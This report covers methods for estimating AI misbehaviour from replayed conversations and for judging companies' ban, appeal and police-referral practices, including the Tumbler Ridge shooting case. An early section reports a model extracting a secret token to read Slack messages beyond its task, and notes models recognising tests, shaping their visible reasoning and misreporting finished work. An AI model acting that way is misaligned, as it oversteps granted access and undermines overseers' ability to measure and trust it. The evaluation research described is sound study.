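The simulation was somewhat less successful with a newer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions.

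The original sessions came from several models, so Astra might mention tests more often in real work too. Even so, the close match between replays and real chats with GPT-5.2 does not hold for Astra's coding work. The measure may also miss some awareness of being tested, because OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning more than earlier models could.

The replays were still useful. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. A serious action is one that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one replay, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer serious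 flags than Sol. Openly stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Independent researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these chats.

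Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less often in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, though 64% is a weak basis for choosing between models.

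Outsiders also cannot read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. When the grader did not see this reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample of behaviours was small.

Some forecasts were much less accurate than the averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and reported that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents, such as misreporting finished work. WildChat contains few examples of people using agents. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single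 greeting.

A public set lets anyone run models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs of these 11 models.

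Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common failures, such as poor refusals and invented facts, may drive both rankings, so the similarity between the rankings may not show that ordinary chats can predict dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with a different judge and got nearly the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

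### Once in ten million

No sample of ordinary conversations is likely to contain a very rare failure unless the sample is enormous. If a failure occurs at rate q, the chance that n independent replays contain none is:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million replays.

| True rate | Average number in a million replays | Chance of seeing none |
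|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |

A 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure would require about 30 million replays. The audit might need many more, because the researchers assumed that it reliably detects a new behaviour only after ten appearances. By the standard they applied to GPT-5.4, ten appearances would take about 200 million replays.

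Even after a million replays with no failures, the true rate could be about three in a million. A service that wrote 100 million replies a day could produce 300 failures daily. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were working instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI's experiments were smaller, and it says they could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

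Selecting hard cases makes the problem much easier. Suppose that all the failures occur in conversations about dangerous biology, which make up one in 1,000 of the total. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations overall then occurs once in 10,000 of these, so 100,000 replays from this group would contain about ten. Multiplying the group's failure rate by its share of traffic recovers the overall rate:

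overall rate = 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

Williams and colleagues propose this kind of weighted sampling for future versions. One drawback is that a classifier would have to search 100 million conversations to find 100,000 on the subject. The method also works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are, because the estimate will leave out any that occur outside the group.

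Pernice and Aranguri reduce the sampling needed by using a version of the model with less safety training, in which the harmful behaviour is common. They measure how the behaviour becomes less frequent as they blend this version with the safer one, then extend the trend to estimate its rate in the safer model. They report needing a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing. The estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the blends they measured.

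Old conversations, however many are replayed, don't contain requests that users have yet to think of. A model with new abilities will attract new uses, and some attackers will try things only once they seem possible. Red teamers can write those requests before release. Past failures are also worth keeping as tests. OpenAI reports that it built adversarial tests from incidents with a long-running agent, and that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

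Hard tests and ordinary use can still give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the model's August update, describes a test in which a simulated user holds long, difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with the updated one, yet an experiment with real users found no increase in bad replies. The simulated conversations may have been unrealistic, or the problem may arise only in long conversations with people in crisis and be too rare for the experiment to detect. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference and keep monitoring after launch.

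## What bans and appeals reveal about false positives: Anthropic's figures

Replaying a conversation has no consequences for the person who wrote it, but a mistake about a live account can cut someone off from their work, and that person may complain. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses, but these counts don't give an error rate.

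### From a flag to a ban

A case can start with a classifier or a user report. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from Claude models, each of which looks for one kind of violation during a conversation. Other software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, users and members of the public can also report content that was shared publicly or that Claude gave them.

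According to *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic statement, rules and thresholds then trigger either an automatic action or a review, and staff audit the automated systems and decide borderline cases.

Anthropic's mildest response is to warn users when it believes their prompts break its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. For customers whose own software sends requests to Claude, the warning depends on violations across the whole account, so it may reflect the conduct of many people. Anthropic can also take away a single tool, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions an option to disable computer use for accounts that show signs of misuse.

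Anthropic can also suspend or close the account. The grounds it lists for a ban are repeated violations of the Usage Policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms of service. It promises to warn people who frequently supply clearly illegal content before suspending them, but it makes no general promise of a warning on its page about bans. Anthropic decides separately whether to tell the police.

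A banned user can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate. The user can still delete the account and export data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review. Anthropic currently tells users to expect slower replies because of a recent launch and more email.

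### Bans rose almost eightfold in six months

The table combines Anthropic's February 2025 figures with its updates from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages come from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
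| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump to 11.4 million. Its description of enforcement mentioned only Usage Policy violations in August 2025, but by January 2026 it also included the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. This change cannot explain the rise by itself, because the January figure, published under the broader description, was still only 1.45 million.

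Fake accounts may explain part of it. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, from a company that sells login software, describes a grey market in accounts with AI providers. Sellers get some of these accounts through fraudulent sign-ups that exploit free trials. A seller who opens thousands of accounts could lose thousands at once. But the fraudulent accounts in campaigns that Anthropic has named equal only about 0.4% of the bans. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* reports about 24,000 in campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies, and about 25,000 in one that it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

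Child abuse cases account for an even smaller share of the bans. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same six months. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only 0.13% of the total.

The share of bans that were appealed barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that nearly all the additional bans hit disposable accounts, because a seller can usually open another account more easily than contest a ban. But someone who automates sign-ups could also automate appeals.

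Anthropic's reversals of bans rose about 25-fold, from about nine a day to about 230, while bans rose much more slowly. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them or more willing to give people a second chance. The mix of bans may also have changed. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why 3.3% and 0.12% are not error rates

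In the second half of 2025, Anthropic issued 1.45 million bans and received about 52,000 appeals, of which about 1,700 succeeded. The successful appeals were 3.3% of all appeals and 0.12% of bans. Neither percentage is likely to be the share of bans that were wrong.

The 3.3% covers only people who appealed, and they are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who ran a scam, which would make the share of wrong bans higher among appeals than among all bans. But it could also be lower, because people who depend on Claude may appeal even after breaking the rules, and innocent casual users may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

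The 0.12% figure depends on the assumption that every ban without a successful appeal was correct. If each appeal concerned a different ban, nearly 1.4 million bans went unchallenged, and the figures don't show how many of those were mistakes. Reviewers can also wrongly reject or accept an appeal.

These effects fit into one equation. Let w be the share of bans that are wrong. Let a be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and s the share of their appeals that succeed, and let a′ and s′ be the same quantities for users who did break the rules. Then:

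reversals / bans = w × a × s + (1 − w) × a′ × s′

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate the left side of the equation, but none of the five quantities on the right. If we assume for simplicity that reviewers never reinstate anyone who broke the rules, the second term disappears and the number of wrong bans is 1,700 / (a × s). The table shows how much this number depends on the values assumed for a and s.

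| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,700 | 0.12% |
| 20% | 50% | 17,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 170,000 | 12% |

All three rows fit Anthropic's published figures, although the last implies 100 times as many mistaken bans as the first. The true number of mistaken bans could also be below 1,700. If reviewers mistakenly accepted 1% of the roughly 50,000 other appeals, about 500 of the reversals would be errors.

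An appeal filed in December may succeed in January, so a growing backlog makes the success rate look too low. Anthropic also does not say whether it counts a second appeal from the same person separately. If it does, fewer than 3.6% of banned users appealed.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that Anthropic bans, so calculating it requires the number of innocent accounts as well as the number of wrong bans. Anthropic does not publish an account total alongside its bans. If 17,000 bans were wrong and there were 50 million innocent accounts, an innocent user would have had a 0.034% chance of being banned, while 1.2% of banned users would be innocent. Someone deciding whether to rely on Claude might be reassured by the first figure, but the second would matter more to someone reviewing an appeal.

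### Bans without a harmful prompt

A ban for signing up from an unsupported country can be correct under Anthropic's rules even if the user made only harmless requests, so it provides no evidence about whether the classifiers can recognise a harmful one. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, mentions someone who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, without having sent a message. If the report is accurate, a classifier for harmful conversations could not have caused that ban.

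Since Anthropic doesn't break down its totals by reason, a large group of easy cases could hide a high error rate in a smaller group. If 90% of the bans in the first half of 2026 were for bulk sign-ups and none of those were reversed, all 42,000 reversals would come from the other 1.14 million bans. The reversal rate for that smaller group would be 3.7%, compared with 0.37% for all bans.

One decision can also suspend many accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO and issues warning* adds that the suspension was deemed a false positive. Depending on how Anthropic counts, the case could appear in its figures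 as one reversal, as more than 60, or not at all if staff restored the accounts outside the appeal process.

### What would measure the mistakes

The most direct way to estimate how many bans are wrong is to have independent reviewers judge a random sample again, including bans that nobody appealed. The reviewers would need the conversations, the account records and the rule that Anthropic applied, and should not know whether the user had appealed. If they found 30 wrong bans in a sample of 1,000, the share of all bans that were wrong would probably be between about 2% and 4%, a far narrower range than can be estimated from appeals. At half an hour per case, the review would take 500 hours.

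If reviewers mislabelled 13% of cases, as raters in Anthropic's 2022 study may have done, a true error rate of 3% would look like 15%. Several reviewers would therefore need to judge each case and discuss any disagreements. Bans for location should be easier to check than bans for something like harassment.

The sample should also cover each reason for a ban separately, or bulk sign-ups might make up nearly all of it. A second sample, of rejected appeals, would show how often Anthropic wrongly rejects them. Finding harmful accounts that Anthropic failed to ban would require a third sample, drawn from accounts still in use.

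Anthropic may already have some of this information. Its older statement says its enforcement team regularly audits its classifiers, but Anthropic doesn't include the results with its ban figures. A review by outsiders would be more convincing, but they would have to read private conversations.

Getting that access from social media companies can be hard. The Appeals Centre, a European body that settles moderation disputes out of court, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs to review the decision. It also disagreed with about 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. People choose which disputes to bring, so 65% is not the error rate for all such removals. For the same reason, Anthropic's 3.3% is not an error rate.

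European law requires some further disclosure. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the EU's reporting template requires companies to state whether they upheld or reversed their decisions after complaints, and how they use automated moderation. The template covers only some features of Claude.ai. Complaint outcomes also have the same weakness as appeal outcomes.

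### Banned users' complaints and Anthropic's position

Many complaints concern the lack of an explanation. Belo's Pato Molina objected that Anthropic had not said which rule his company broke and that the only way to appeal was a Google form. 新智元 describes a developer who lost a paid account on October 3, 2026. Anthropic rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy and, after a second attempt, told the developer that the decision was final. Without a specific reason, an innocent user has little idea what evidence to send, which probably makes valid appeals less likely to succeed. A detailed explanation could help a real attacker avoid detection, but naming the broad rule would reveal little.

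The 10.5% success rate for appeals doesn't establish 新智元's conclusion that appeals are almost useless and that Anthropic would rather ban innocent people than miss a guilty one. If nine out of ten people who appealed had broken the rules, a perfect review process would reject nine out of ten appeals.

Other complaints concern identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a government identity document and a live selfie to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that several people lost access after submitting Russian passports. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. A ban based on the passport alone would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published policy, which restricts locations and does not mention citizenship.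 But Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality was responsible, and the users' other activity is not public. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in either China or Russia.

Anthropic had not commented on these complaints when the two articles appeared. The next month, it put new rules into effect. These rules exclude people and businesses in unsupported regions, and companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

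A user in Georgia published a letter, quoted by Meduza, that attributes a ban to automated signals "reviewed by our team to confirm the system's findings". Nobody has authenticated the letter, but it fits Anthropic's general position that it combines automated systems with human review. The number of bans suggests that the human review is often brief. Five minutes on each of 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for about 900 people. Staff may instead review similar accounts together, or check only some of them.

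EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that customers who broke the company's rules supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or closed their accounts. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, and warned that this could slow its growth. It therefore has a financial reason not to ban paying customers carelessly, though this does little to protect people with free accounts. The company also cautioned that some users could return through replacement accounts. Banning them again can raise the ban total, and innocent users who open a new account instead of appealing are missing from the appeal figures.

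## Flagged, banned and not reported: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A ban stops someone from using one account. If reviewers think that person might hurt somebody, they also have to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada. It banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

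### A ban without a call to the police

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the case began with a flag from automated systems that scan for misuse, including signs that someone is using ChatGPT to further violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers found a violation, which was enough for a ban, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

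About a dozen OpenAI staff debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause a person and their family.

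On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home and six people at the local school before dying by suicide. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. Once the user's name became public, the company discovered a second ChatGPT account and reported it to the police too. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed this user.

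The ban closed the account that OpenAI knew about, but the user kept talking to ChatGPT through a second account that the company had not detected. If OpenAI had left the first account open and watched it, reviewers might have seen stronger evidence, but the company would have been knowingly serving someone it considered dangerous.

The Wall Street Journal reports that police had visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers may not have known any of this, and the police did not know about the conversations.

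Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. Fortune (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### How a conversation reaches the police

Four days after the apology became public, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes a review process that narrows a very large number of conversations, in stages, to a few referrals.

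| Stage | What happens | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools examine what users write and how they behave | A flag, or no action |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time | Dismissal, low priority, a ban or escalation |
| Investigation | Staff assess the overall risk by structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts advising on difficult cases | A referral, or no referral |
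| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people | Police decide what to do |

OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them to the police, and it handles most bans for violence without involving anyone else. It does not publish its structured criteria or the number of cases that reach each stage, and it does not give time limits or say who makes the final decision. Banned users can appeal, but the company describes no way to contest a referral, and a successful appeal could not undo a police visit.

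OpenAI has changed its criterion for referrals since it banned the account. O'Leary explains that reviewers now allow for users who may pose an imminent risk even if they do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. For instance, someone might mention a weapon and a grievance without naming a place or a date. A strict demand for evidence of planning could lead a reviewer not to refer that case, but the new criterion allows a referral if the rest of the evidence is worrying enough. The risk must still be imminent and credible, so the change mainly affects what counts as evidence.

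O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered it today. Under the new criterion, OpenAI should report more real attackers, but it will also report more people who would never have attacked anyone. OpenAI has not published an estimate of either effect.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criterion with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work probably came before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criterion. Reviewing the most worrying ones might have led to a referral in time.

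In the letter, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that another 30 people present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed complaints in September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding the attack.

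The September complaints go further than the earlier press reports. They allege that OpenAI's investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him, "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim believed to be true but made without direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that political and public-relations concerns play no role in such cases.

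British Columbia filed its own suit in California on September 21. The province asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The accounts fall into several groups, which news coverage can easily blur.

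| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| About a dozen staff debated a referral, and some urged one | Unnamed people, through the press | OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral |
| Investigators recommended a referral and executives overruled them for reasons of image | The victims' lawsuits | OpenAI denies that Lehane or public relations influenced the decision |
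| A call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia | An allegation in its lawsuit |

OpenAI has asked the U.S. court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits. It argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them because they concern the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Because this argument is about where to hold a trial, a ruling on it may reveal little about whether OpenAI should have called the police.

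More evidence emerged in December. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company lost its bid to keep the conversations confidential, and NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court filings that quote them. A complaint now alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its reviewers found no planning that met its threshold.

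Outsiders can now compare some of the conversations with that threshold, but a fair comparison would use only what reviewers could see in June 2025. Material from the second account may be relevant to whether OpenAI should have caught a returning user, or to how ChatGPT behaved, but it cannot show that the reviewers misjudged the first account.

### What 200 referrals leave out

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It had previously referred apparently only 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The summary adds that some staff wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make 800 referrals a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

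The new criterion probably explains some of the increase. More users, better detection and fear of another lawsuit could also have contributed. The two figures may also count different things, since one comes from a newspaper's sources and the other from the company.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what OpenAI left out. The company did not break the total down by country, agency or type of threat. It gave no earlier quarter for comparison, and did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from or how many led to arrests or charges. The figure shows that OpenAI now refers cases regularly, but not how often the company is right.

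OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

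By those dates, his detention began around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators saw only one side of each exchange, and an answer to a leading question could look like a spontaneous threat. It is not clear from his detention whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in custody for something he would never have done.

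OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful additions would be how many cases staff investigated but did not refer to the police, and what the police concluded about the cases they received.

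OpenAI publishes more precise counts of some other disclosures. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, along with 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. The child-safety total is hundreds of times larger than the number of violence referrals, but the reviewers' task is different because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation usually requires them to predict what somebody will do.

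OpenAI is also adding responses that stop short of referring users to the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. These measures give reviewers a way to respond to cases that worry them but fall below the threshold for calling the police. They might also lead a determined user to switch to another chatbot.

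### When Anthropic did call the police

Unlike OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case, Anthropic reported a user in Florida in September 2026. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a woman allegedly told Claude on September 26 that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring detected the messages. Human reviewers read them because they were so severe, then reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident.

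By September 30 she faced a felony charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The sheriff said she later described using AI like a "diary". The charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction would not prove that she intended to carry it out. But she had allegedly named a target and mentioned a weapon, so reviewers had two of the three details that OpenAI no longer requires. Reporting her seems reasonable on those facts, whether or not she meant the threat.

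Anthropic also reports threats against its own staff. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records, obtained by the San Francisco Standard, of at least nine reports that Anthropic made to the city's police in 2026. In five cases, the user had made the threat in a conversation with Claude or customer support. Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses in all five, although its own security staff sometimes doubted that the threat was credible.

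One of the five was a customer in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund and wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with a pistol. An employee considered the threat credible because a background check had found a history of violence. The man later agreed that Anthropic had been right to report him, and said the company had never banned him. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge user without making a report, so neither company requires one of these measures before taking the other.

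In another case, a user claimed in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the user made the threat on a Friday and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. A third user threatened to bomb the company's headquarters that same afternoon, and Anthropic filed its report the next day. If either threat had been real, the report would probably have come too late. Lowering the threshold for reporting can prevent an imminent attack only if reviewers also work quickly.

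Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, but does not establish when it will do so. Brinsa objects that Anthropic publishes no threshold for reporting and does not explain who decides or how quickly, but does not argue that it should have stayed silent in either the Florida case or the rifle case. The San Francisco reports are a poor guide to how Anthropic treats other threats, because any company is likely to be especially cautious when its own employees are the target.

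### Reasons to report more cases

People who want a lower threshold can point to the difference in harm. A needless visit from the police is frightening, but a missed attack can kill many people. Suppose that p is the chance that a user will attack, s the chance that a report would prevent it, H the harm of the attack and C the harm of reporting someone harmless. On this simple view, a report does more good than harm when:

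p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

So p must be greater than C / (C + sH). If an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a mistaken report, and a report prevents one real attack in ten, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. Reporting would then be right even if nearly all the reports concerned harmless people. Requiring "credible and imminent planning" looks much too strict by this calculation.

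Police can also combine a report with facts that a chatbot company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, they knew about the mental-health visits and the guns, so a conversation that seemed ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked more serious to them. Without making an arrest, an officer could respond to a report by visiting the home, speaking to the family or looking again at access to guns.

Some OpenAI staff reached a similar conclusion before the attack, so the criticism of the decision is not based only on hindsight. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada-wide standards with clear thresholds for reporting. Under common rules, whether the police hear about a threat would at least not depend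 on which chatbot the user chose.

### Reasons to report fewer

The calculation changes a lot if mistaken reports do more harm than a brief visit. The Brazilian farmer lost 54 days of freedom over an accusation he denies, and an encounter with armed police can go badly for someone in a mental-health crisis. If a mistaken report is ten times as harmful as in the earlier example, and a report prevents only one real attack in 100, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 9%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but neither is absurd, and they lead to very different policies.

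Reports also take up police time. Officers who receive hundreds of weak reports may respond more slowly to a strong one, or stop taking the source seriously. Weak reports are hard to avoid because real attackers are so rare.

Finding more people to report also requires more surveillance. If OpenAI refers one in 20 of the accounts its staff examine closely, 800 referrals a year mean that employees read the private conversations of 16,000 people, most of whom would never know. A lower threshold could increase this number considerably, because reviewers would have to look closely at milder cases.

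The users who most need to talk may then stop doing so. The woman in Florida compared AI to a diary, and the sheriff publicly warned that "you are never truly anonymous". Someone with violent thoughts but no plan could reasonably decide it is safer to tell a chatbot nothing. That person would lose any benefit of ChatGPT's efforts to calm users and direct them to help, and OpenAI would lose the chance to notice if the thoughts became a plan. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no conversations to count.

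Lawsuits may push companies towards reporting too much despite these drawbacks. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over one case it did not report. People reported by mistake may have less money and public sympathy, and weaker legal grounds for suing. A legal duty to report could add to this pressure if it punished missed threats but not careless reports, so a good rule would have to address both.

### Why one tragedy cannot set the threshold

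Knowing that the banned user later killed people makes the warning signs look clearer than they were in June 2025. To judge whether OpenAI's reporting threshold was too high, we would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying and what their owners went on to do, and we can't learn that from this one case.

The table applies the two invented thresholds, 0.1% and 9%, to groups of different sizes. It assumes that exactly one person in each group will carry out an attack and that reviewers cannot tell the members apart.

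| Equally worrying accounts | Chance that any one owner attacks | Report at a 0.1% threshold? | Report at a 9% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 0.2% | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | No | No |

The public facts about Tumbler Ridge fit every row. If only ten accounts a year had looked this serious, OpenAI should have reported them all, but if 20,000 had, doing so would have sent police after 19,999 harmless people. The staff debate suggests the case was unusual, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its staff have such debates.

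For the same reason, OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criterion is better. Anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about, just as a filter may do well on the examples used to train it. A rule that referred every user who mentioned a gun would also have caught this case. A proper test of the new criterion would use cases whose outcomes its designers did not know.

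It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's claim that one call could have done so may be right, since the police might have removed the guns again or watched the user more closely. But they already knew about the risk to some extent, had acted on it before, and would have had to prevent an attack that was still eight months away. Estimating how often reports prevent violence would require many cases, including ones in which the police received a warning and the person attacked anyway.

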